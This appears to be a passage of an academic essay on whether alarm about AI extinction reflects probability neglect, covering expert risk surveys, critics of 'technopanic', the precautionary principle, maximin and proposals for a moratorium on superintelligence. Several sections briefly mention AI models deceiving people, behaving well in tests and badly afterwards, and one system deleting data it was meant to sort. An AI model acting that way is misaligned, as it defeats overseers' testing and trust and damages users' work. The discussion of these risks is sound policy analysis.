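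Critics suspected that these changes served a political purpose. Dudley (2025), who had commented on the draft, thought OMB seemed to have designed the revision to steer analyses towards particular results. An agency that wants to regulate can usually justify more regulation if it uses a lower discount rate and allows for risk aversion. But the older defaults push results in the opposite direction, so the criticism is a reason to defend each assumption openly rather than to prefer the old ones.

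The revision did not last long enough to show how agencies would use it. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. That same month, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Agencies that cannot estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe are therefore again advised to present a range of plausible scenarios, discuss which seems most likely, and consider more research before acting. The 2003 version does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results, as Farber complained when it was previously in force.

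## Is alarm about AI a case of probability neglect?

Some critics of AI regulation call the fear of human extinction a panic. To show that it involves probability neglect, they would need evidence that people's concern stays about the same when their estimate of the probability changes a great deal. A voter who wants heavy spending to prevent a 10 per cent chance of extinction may well be neglecting probability if she wants the same spending after learning that the chance is 1 in 100,000. Her alarm at 10 per cent is not evidence of neglect, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction is a good reason for alarm.

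Yes-or-no questions about policy can make people seem to neglect probability when they don't. If a law is worth its cost at any probability above 1 per cent, someone who supports it at both 2 per cent and 20 per cent has made no mistake. A fair test would measure how much people would give up, as the arsenic experiment did, or use probabilities on both sides of the break-even point. It would also need to establish what probability people believe, since someone who doubts an official figure will respond to their own estimate.

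### The technopanic charge

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make the fullest version of the charge in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to people who exaggerate threats to frighten politicians into stopping useful innovation. The signs they look for include religious language about godlike machines, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping controls that ignore the drawbacks.

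Much of their evidence consists of quotations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in 2023 for an end to all large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" because people cannot otherwise deal with a threat to the species. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wrote that there were "so many ways to wipe out humanity".

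Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also describe incentives to raise alarm about AI. A company that calls its product dangerous is advertising the product's power, and organisations that work on extinction risk need donors to take the risk seriously. Editors want readers, and one at the *Guardian* reported that an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Monmouth University polls found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023.

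None of this shows that people worry about AI without regard to probability. Monmouth asked how worried people were, but not how likely they thought the threat was. ChatGPT came out between the two polls, so people may have become more worried because they now thought the danger more likely. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier survey in which GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, did ask about likelihood. On average, Americans gave harmful consequences of AI a 45 per cent chance of occurring within ten years, the joint lowest figure among 15 global risks. They also rated the likely impact lower than that of every other risk except climate change. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say AI worried people little at the time, which would fit these low estimates.

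Some of the quotations come closer to neglect. Mostaque's remark is what Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, since a long list of ways to wipe out humanity does not show that any of them is likely. Hoel recommends fear as a tactic, much as Sunstein recommends vivid images for dangers that the public ignores. But other people in the paper give very high probabilities. Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at zero, employees of the AI company Anthropic spoke of a 20 per cent chance of imminent doom, and the investor Jaan Tallinn had met nobody in an AI laboratory who put the risk below 1 per cent. Their estimates may be badly wrong, but their alarm is consistent with them.

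Some people support slowing AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories of a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and many were more concerned about present problems.

The paper describes frightening stories spreading through the media, which is closer to an availability cascade than to probability neglect. To correct a cascade, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues would need evidence that the danger is smaller than people think. They offer little beyond a history of false alarms, including a panic about electricity and Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that humanity would perish by the end of the century without a world government. That history is some reason to discount new alarms, but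 it leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as those about asbestos. They also advise policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". Taken literally, this would give no weight to any disaster that has not yet happened, however likely it was.

### How likely do the worried think it is?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly supported Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned with a warning about extinction. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade (Fortune, 2026). He thought the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable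 than people, which might emerge once AI systems can improve themselves.

Others have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios also reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. If Hubinger does not believe his own figure, he is misleading people about the probability, but if he does, his alarm is not probability neglect.

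The main reply to the technopanic charge is that two people can both calculate expected value correctly and still disagree completely about policy because they estimate the chance of extinction differently. One might put it at 1 in a million and the other at 10 per cent.

Surveys show how wide that dispute is. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, using three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked about the same outcome within 100 years, and the third about that outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of the first question to 89 people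 who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another. The table includes the results that Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

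| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half: about 0% to 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean: 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Same, with the word "unimpeded" added | About 50% | Mean: 50.5% |
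| Harvard audience, after the event | Same | About 70% | |

The researchers' mean is more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99 per cent, and found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

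These figures are hard to compare. The 5 per cent median includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, while the tournament asked only about extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the institute's newer expert panel, which forecasts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. Time frames matter too. If Hubinger's 10 per cent per decade continued until 2100, the total risk would be about 54 per cent, though he did not say that the rate would continue. The tournament and the researcher survey are several years old, and AI has advanced considerably since.

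The Harvard audience was self-selected, so its estimates are weak evidence of what most people think. The increase in the median, about 20 percentage points after a single event, is more informative. It suggests that people can become more alarmed because they now think the danger is more likely, and that their estimates had little basis.

### Do these numbers deserve any weight?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that forecasters cannot justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to the frequency of similar events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory. Astronomers use both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither. They might look at animal extinctions or the industrial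 revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster's record cannot settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for a 1 in 1 million risk. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates some dangers, but the two differ on few events, and never by more than 1 percentage point, so their scores are almost identical. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

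That result depends heavily on the size of the exaggeration. In their calculation, the number of forecasts needed to detect it is roughly 1 ÷ (lowest figure given)^4, so a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent would stand out after about 10,000 forecasts. A good record is better evidence against that habit than against a habit of rounding up to 1 per cent, although skill at predicting ordinary events may still not carry over to extinction. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replies that stated probabilities at least let others see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, but not as evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

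They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they hold that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures. That may be a fair way to assign the burden of proof, but it makes their list of biases a one-sided guide to the true risk. Data on present harms are not a reliable basis for a low estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this figure would cover only today's technology.

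If no probability assigned to an AI catastrophe deserves any weight, the charge of probability neglect also fails, because a critic cannot call the odds meaningless and then fault frightened people for ignoring them. Sunstein's concession about Knightian uncertainty implies this.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different complaint, that experts turn vague fears into precise probabilities, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent, while others treat 10 per cent as an emergency. As in the insurance experiments, a probability may mean little to people who have nothing to compare it with.

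Narayanan and Kapoor take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. A forecast of nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions nobody has yet made. They regard as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, because it depends on assumptions that research could test. A robot that stole paper clips when told to fetch them quickly would fail an early trial, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

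That is a good reason to doubt stories about machines that follow orders too literally, but a weaker answer to the possibility that a system behaves well during trials and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. If deception improves faster than detection, good trial results will be less reassuring.

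Calling a risk speculative also doesn't establish how large it is. A 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike was worth investigating even though it might have turned out to be zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that policymakers can give such risks a low priority. The asteroid comparison is also limited because astronomers can study an asteroid without making a collision more likely, while some of the evidence about advanced AI may be available only after someone has built it.

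In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay. He argues that although human extinction caused by AI would be unprecedented, each step toward it has precedents. People would have to build AI that surpassed them in general ability, fail to align it with human interests, and then lose out to it. Machines already surpass people at chess and Go. One AI system, meant to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and species have been going extinct 100 to 1,000 times faster since people came to dominate the planet. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the results.

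The method makes disagreements easier to find, but it does not resolve them. Two people might choose these figures for Tokson's three steps:

- sceptical: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 per cent
- worried: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5 per cent

Neither set of inputs is absurd, yet one answer is 315 times the other. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates combined uncertain inputs and calculated an average risk of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, but warns that an average can mislead when the inputs vary this much. Tokson's precedents show that each step could happen, but they do little to narrow the range. Invasive species, for instance, differ from AI because the animals they replaced did not design and test them.

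Tokson also overstates the agreement among experts. He cites a survey in which a majority of them put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. But one version of the 2023 question had a median answer of 5 per cent, which means at least half of those who answered it gave 5 per cent or less. He argues more convincingly that governments need not wait for precise figures, since they already regulate pandemics and climate change without them. But he then recommends maximin, which disregards probabilities and so fits badly with his own method of multiplying the probabilities of each step. If that method gives usable figures, regulators should use them.

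### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before people can ignore it?

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. If L is the loss, p its probability and c the cost of looking into it, then on a simple expected-value view people can ignore the danger only when:

p × L < c

If the possible loss is a thousand times greater, the probability must be a thousand times smaller for the expected loss to be the same. Institutions already consider how harmful different mistakes would be. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person would be worse.

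Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that its rubber seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to commercial aviation's, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to humanity.

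By this standard, even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times too high. Price criticises *Nature* for a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have known that the risk was small enough to dismiss, though he does not claim that the warnings are right. A person who treats a 1 per cent chance of extinction as zero makes the same kind of mistake as the people in the seat belt study.

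But the low bar applies to taking a danger seriously, which may require only some research and attention. A moratorium would require far greater sacrifices, so it needs a higher probability to justify it. The principle also cannot set priorities by itself. If the tolerable risk fell in strict proportion as the number of deaths rose, NASA's target for a crew of seven would imply a limit of about 1 in 114 trillion for 8 billion people. Almost any story about the end of the world would then warrant attention, as in Pascal's mugging. Price partly avoids this by asking decision-makers to listen to relevant experts, though he acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree.

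### How does the public respond?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how frightening news about AI affects people's views. Across three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read either five headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about AI's threats to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

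Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about human extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was not significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this.

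Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks much less likely than immediate harms, so they had not neglected probability. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than biased software or lost jobs, so this looks more like insensitivity to the size of a disaster than to its probability. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, because it leaves little room above outcomes that people already consider very serious.

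Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the complaint largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stories about catastrophe might still influence funding, expertise and regulators' priorities, even if they don't change individual opinion.

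Among American voters, underreaction may be more common than panic. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name it. The poll does not prove that they neglected the stakes, because some may have been thinking of a distant future or doubted that politicians could do anything about it. Voters do not seem to favour the most extreme remedies either. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred safety measures over either an outright ban or no regulation.

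No published experiment appears to have varied the stated probability of an AI catastrophe to see whether concern changes. The closest studies are surveys of people's existing beliefs. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, and whether AI progress should slow down or pause. Such surveys can show whether people who think a catastrophe more likely are also keener to slow AI, but not whether the same people would think differently if the probability changed. This is because people who give high estimates may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust technology companies.

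A direct test could adapt Sunstein's arsenic experiment. Researchers would give randomly assigned groups a probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, with either a plain or a vivid description of the catastrophe. They would then ask people what probability they believed, and how much income they would give up or how many years of delay they would accept to remove the risk. If the answers rose with the probability after the plain description but hardly rose after the vivid one, critics of AI alarm would have the evidence they now lack.

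The same experiment could test whether hope also makes people neglect probability. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain that news coverage favours exaggerated stories about AI saving humanity as well as destroying it. When OpenAI set up a team to control superintelligence in 2023, it said the technology could help solve many of the world's most important problems and could also lead to extinction, but it gave no probability for either. The evidence that attractive outcomes make people less sensitive to the odds is weak, as the failed replication of the kiss experiment suggests. Still, someone who argues for faster development by describing a cure for cancer needs to say how likely AI is to find one, and how much sooner, just as someone who describes extinction needs to say how likely that is.

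## Do risks on both sides defeat the case for slowing AI?

Slowing AI means delaying more capable AI systems through any policy, from required approval before release to an international moratorium. Such a policy can also do harm, for example by delaying a cure, so a strong precautionary principle would forbid both developing AI and slowing it. Sunstein made the general argument in *A Concluding Note*, the last chapter of *Laws of Fear*, calling the principle "literally incoherent" because regulation can create risks.

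Pointing out that slowing AI also carries risks is a good reply to anyone whose only reason for slowing it is that AI might cause serious harm. But a principle that forbids both options gives no reason to prefer either, so the reply cannot show that slowing AI would be a mistake. To show that, critics have to compare the harms on both sides for a particular policy, because a few weeks of testing and a worldwide ban carry very different risks.

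### The critics' argument

In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, attack the strong form of the principle. Much like Sunstein, they object that precautions create problems of their own. For example, bans on genetically modified crops can lower yields, so farmers clear more forest and greenhouse gas emissions rise.

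One of their AI examples is Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital trained on the health records of 700,000 people. It predicts diseases such as schizophrenia, which doctors struggle to foresee, but its developers find it hard to explain individual predictions. A law that allowed only explainable systems would protect patients from mistakes that nobody can explain, but it might leave some patients undiagnosed.

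The argument works well against most of the 11 policies that Castro and McLaughlin criticise, which include bans on delivery robots and permits for driverless lorries. They recommend replacing precaution with an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technologies by default and regulate only where other remedies will not suffice. They reason that the overwhelming majority of new technologies do more good than harm and pose modest, reversible risks. However, the good record of most technologies is weak evidence about AI, which many experts suspect is an exception.

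Castro and McLaughlin accept that the precautionary principle makes sense for some technologies, such as nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. They exclude AI because they think an AI catastrophe is far too unlikely. They quote the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, to that of someone accidentally building the space station out of Lego. Their case on extinction therefore depends on an estimate of probability, which, if right, makes the paralysis argument unnecessary. If the estimate is too low, their exception for nuclear power would seem to cover AI as well.

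The legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) dealt with extinction more directly in *Accelerating AI*. He was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to abandon research that could lead to machines as capable as humans. McGinnis argued that AI would help governments judge other dangers, from asteroids to nanotechnology, and see which fears were groundless. A government that slowed AI out of caution would therefore face other dangers with worse information. This is a version of the paralysis argument, but it supports only AI that is good at analysis, which may not need to surpass people at everything.

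McGinnis was less convincing about the danger from AI itself. He wrote that the threat "can be dissolved if there is a substantial possibility" of building friendly AI, meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. But even a 90 per cent chance of building it leaves a 10 per cent chance of failure. He thought the remaining threats were probably manageable, because a machine that has not evolved by natural selection need not seek power, and programmers could teach an indifferent one to weigh human values. He wanted the government to fund research on friendly AI, with panels of scientists choosing the projects.

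In a later chapter, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), McGinnis argued that regulation would hold back AI because regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous. His expert panels would face the same problem, since they would have to recognise the safe ones. The worst mistake is to let a disastrous project go ahead, so it would not be enough for him to reply that funding the wrong project only wastes money, whereas banning the wrong one stops useful work. His objection is also weaker against a rule that requires tests of finished systems, because the regulator can examine how a system behaves without predicting where research will lead.

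### What would delay cost?

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is losing the good that more capable AI would have done in the meantime. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Castro and McLaughlin cite a forecast by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could raise the world's output by 14 per cent by 2030. Delayed wealth is still worth having, but the harm from delaying a cure is irreversible for people who die before it arrives.

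Supporters of a moratorium answer that it would postpone most of these gains, while extinction would end them for good. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could go on using existing AI, so they would lose only the benefits of more capable systems. Those benefits may still be large, and Scher and colleagues list their loss among the treaty's drawbacks.

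A second risk of slowing AI is that careful developers may stop while careless ones continue. McGinnis warned that if the United States gave up AI, rogue nations would have more reason to develop it. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

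McGinnis thought such a treaty would be impossible to verify because people could do AI research in a garage, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant. This part of his argument is now outdated, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But better methods can produce the same ability with fewer chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could make their treaty less effective.

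How much a lost lead matters depends on whether a cautious leader is more likely to keep control of its AI. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues believe, a careful developer would lose control of it too, so it matters little whether that developer builds it first. If care greatly improves the odds of keeping control, a lead is valuable, though mainly because the leader can use some of it for safety work. A developer six months ahead could test a system for three months and still be first. Fear of rivals is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country but a weak one to a short review.

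A third worry is that progress would jump when a pause ended. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and a pause lasts three years. Without the pause, developers might double the size of their training runs three times, with a year after each doubling to look for problems. After the pause, they could increase the size eightfold at once and lose the chance to learn from the smaller steps.

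The obvious remedy is to lift the limit gradually. The treaty would let governments change the permitted size of training runs at any time. It would also restrict research on better methods, so less unused progress would build up. Lifting the limit gradually works if governments end the pause by agreement, but not if the treaty collapses because a major country leaves, since that country's developers could then use all the chips they had access to.

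A pause might also never end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors, which became part of a complete withdrawal from nuclear power. A moratorium on AI could likewise last, because developers may never be able to prove that an advanced system is safe. If people fear that a system will hide its intentions during tests, good test results will not reassure them. Workers who fear for their jobs might also want to keep the ban, whatever the tests show.

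Not every moratorium lasts. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, and resumed them under safety guidelines soon afterwards. A law can include an expiry date, so that legislators have to vote to continue it. Later generations can also lift a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. But the institutions that enforce a ban could be hard to remove. If the cost of training a given system halved every year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years, and inspectors would have to watch many more people. Opponents fear that a ban of several decades would eventually require a worldwide police state. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

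### Ball and Tegmark on bans and approval

Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate from 2025, shows how much these objections depend on the policy. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement that year calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban.

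Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would also cover useful systems, such as one that solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. He added that researchers cannot learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an authorised group could do that, and the group might become a monopoly or a cartel of governments, which could also be dangerous.

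Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could work like drug regulation, where a company gives independent experts evidence of a product's benefits and harms, and they decide whether to approve it. He also cited nuclear power, where he said a company has to show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor.

This answers the objection about definitions and weakens the one about monopoly, since any company could apply. Ball also objected to approval because nobody has safety standards for a technology as general as AI, whereas aviation regulators can check parts against known standards without requiring proof that a plane will never crash. He also expected established industries to capture the agency, for instance by persuading it to reject systems that would eliminate jobs. The lack of standards is a problem for the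 reactor comparison, because a company would have to calculate the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify. The risk of capture is a reason to limit the agency's remit to catastrophic harm, although Ball doubted that politicians would keep it so narrow.

Ball preferred to rely mainly on lawsuits against reckless companies, but he conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the largest disasters. A company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could not pay $100 trillion in damages, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. So he agreed that governments have a role in preventing such disasters. He opposed Tegmark's approach mainly because he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction, and because he expected regulation to have many side effects.

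### The case for precaution

Other legal scholars use the precautionary principle to argue for regulation. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They maintain that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers threats to the existence of humanity. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

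Their wording is close to the weak principle, which Sunstein accepts. This version forbids nothing, so the paralysis argument does not apply to it. But it gives states little guidance on how much to do, and a modest licensing law might satisfy it as well as a moratorium would. The right to life does not settle the matter either, since a state that delays a life-saving treatment also affects people's lives. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

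Tokson goes further and recommends maximin, but his example is mild. He calls SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, "a small step in the right direction". (The governor vetoed it that month.) Maximin cannot support a small step. The bill might have made a catastrophe less likely, but extinction would still have been possible, so the worst case would have been the same with or without it. Tokson also sensibly concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of AI outweighed its uncertain harms, but maximin takes no account of benefits. His argument is better read as a case for reducing a serious risk when doing so doesn't require giving up too much.

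That is roughly Sunstein's position, and both camps can find support in his 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty. He asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. He lists AI among the problems that can justify strong protective measures when the odds of catastrophe are unknown. But he also gives "certain uses of artificial intelligence" as a possible example of a technology that governments should not ban, because even its lowest estimated benefits exceed its costs. Sunstein does not say whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence, and his answer would presumably depend on the costs of a halt.

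### Does AI meet Rawls's conditions?

AI comes close to meeting Rawls's first condition for maximin, which is that people cannot assign reliable probabilities. Estimates of the chance of extinction run from almost zero to near certainty, and no one has a convincing way to narrow them. But the harms from a moratorium are just as uncertain. Nobody can state the chance that a ban would lead to a war or delay a particular cure by 20 years.

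Extinction clearly meets the condition that people could hardly accept the outcome. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which is more open to dispute, and people who agree with Castro and McLaughlin would say that this threat is not realistic. But many leading researchers put the danger at 5 or 10 per cent. Even if their figures are little more than guesses, the danger is hard to dismiss the way one might dismiss Manson's story about a climate treaty that ends in dictatorship.

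The hardest condition to meet is that people care little for gains above the minimum that caution guarantees. Under a moratorium, that minimum would be roughly life today, with today's AI. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with that, but someone with a fatal disease that better AI might help cure would not be, because the guaranteed minimum is hardly acceptable to them. The same is true of people in severe poverty, if AI would make the world much richer.

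Supporters of a moratorium could reply that the condition concerns gains people would lose for good, and that a temporary halt only delays them. This is a fair point about a short pause. If a year's delay removed the danger of extinction, most people would probably accept it, though not those who would have been cured during that year. But Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last decades, which is longer than many people alive today can wait. A policy that might eliminate the worst case would therefore deprive people of something they value greatly, and policies that require little sacrifice are unlikely to eliminate it.

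Sunstein would accept a very large loss to prevent a climate catastrophe only if the catastrophe's probability was demonstrable and not very low. An estimated 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI is not very low, but nobody has demonstrated that the estimate is right. By that standard, the case for a moratorium that would impose very large losses is incomplete. A precaution with smaller losses may need less evidence.

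### Could a moratorium end as badly?

Maximin also requires that the cautious option have a better worst case than the bold one. A moratorium could itself turn out terribly. The treaty would be enforced with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting forbidden projects, and an attack on another nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. The inspectors' powers could help a government impose a lasting tyranny. A pandemic might kill people whom better AI would have saved.

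Most of these outcomes, though terrible, would leave survivors, who could eventually recover. But a secret project might also evade the inspectors and build the superintelligence that the treaty was meant to prevent. The worst case is therefore extinction with or without a moratorium, so maximin favours neither.

A defender of the moratorium can break this tie by arguing that extinction is less likely with the treaty than without it. Scher and colleagues argue this way when they say that racing towards superintelligence carries greater risks than their agreement. This is a claim about probability, but it doesn't require a figure for either risk, just as people can judge that a locked door makes burglary less likely without knowing the burglary rate. Critics can dispute it by arguing, as McGinnis did, that a ban would leave the research to the least careful developers.

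If the worst case is equally bad whether or not AI is slowed, maximin alone gives no reason to slow it, but slowing it could still be justified if that makes the worst case less likely. Whether it does depends on how well an agreement is enforced. An agreement that inspectors could verify would probably make extinction less likely if superintelligence is as dangerous as the agreement's supporters believe, but one that only honest countries kept might make it more likely.

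### One release or the whole series?

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a problem for any rule that applies above a threshold of risk. She is responding to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive powerful AI, for instance by banning it. Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead politicians to ban it, because what the principle requires depends on how many decisions they consider together.

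Suppose each release of a slightly more advanced system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. A regulator who considers one release at a time will approve it for its benefits, perhaps in medicine or public services. But the risks add up, as they did in the ruin example, and after 500 releases the total chance of extinction is about 4.9 per cent, which is too high under most versions of the principle. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the single release or all 500. The regulator also can't simply stop when the total reaches the limit, because the limit is likely to be vague and one more release never seems to make the difference.

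Benefits add up across the whole series as well as risks, so considering them together does not automatically favour caution. Society may lose very little if a regulator refuses one release, but refusing all 500 would mean giving up most of what AI could offer. A regulator who considers the whole series therefore has to weigh a large total risk against a large total benefit, instead of comparing two small quantities. This is still better than judging each release separately, because the regulator can see a danger that would otherwise be missed.

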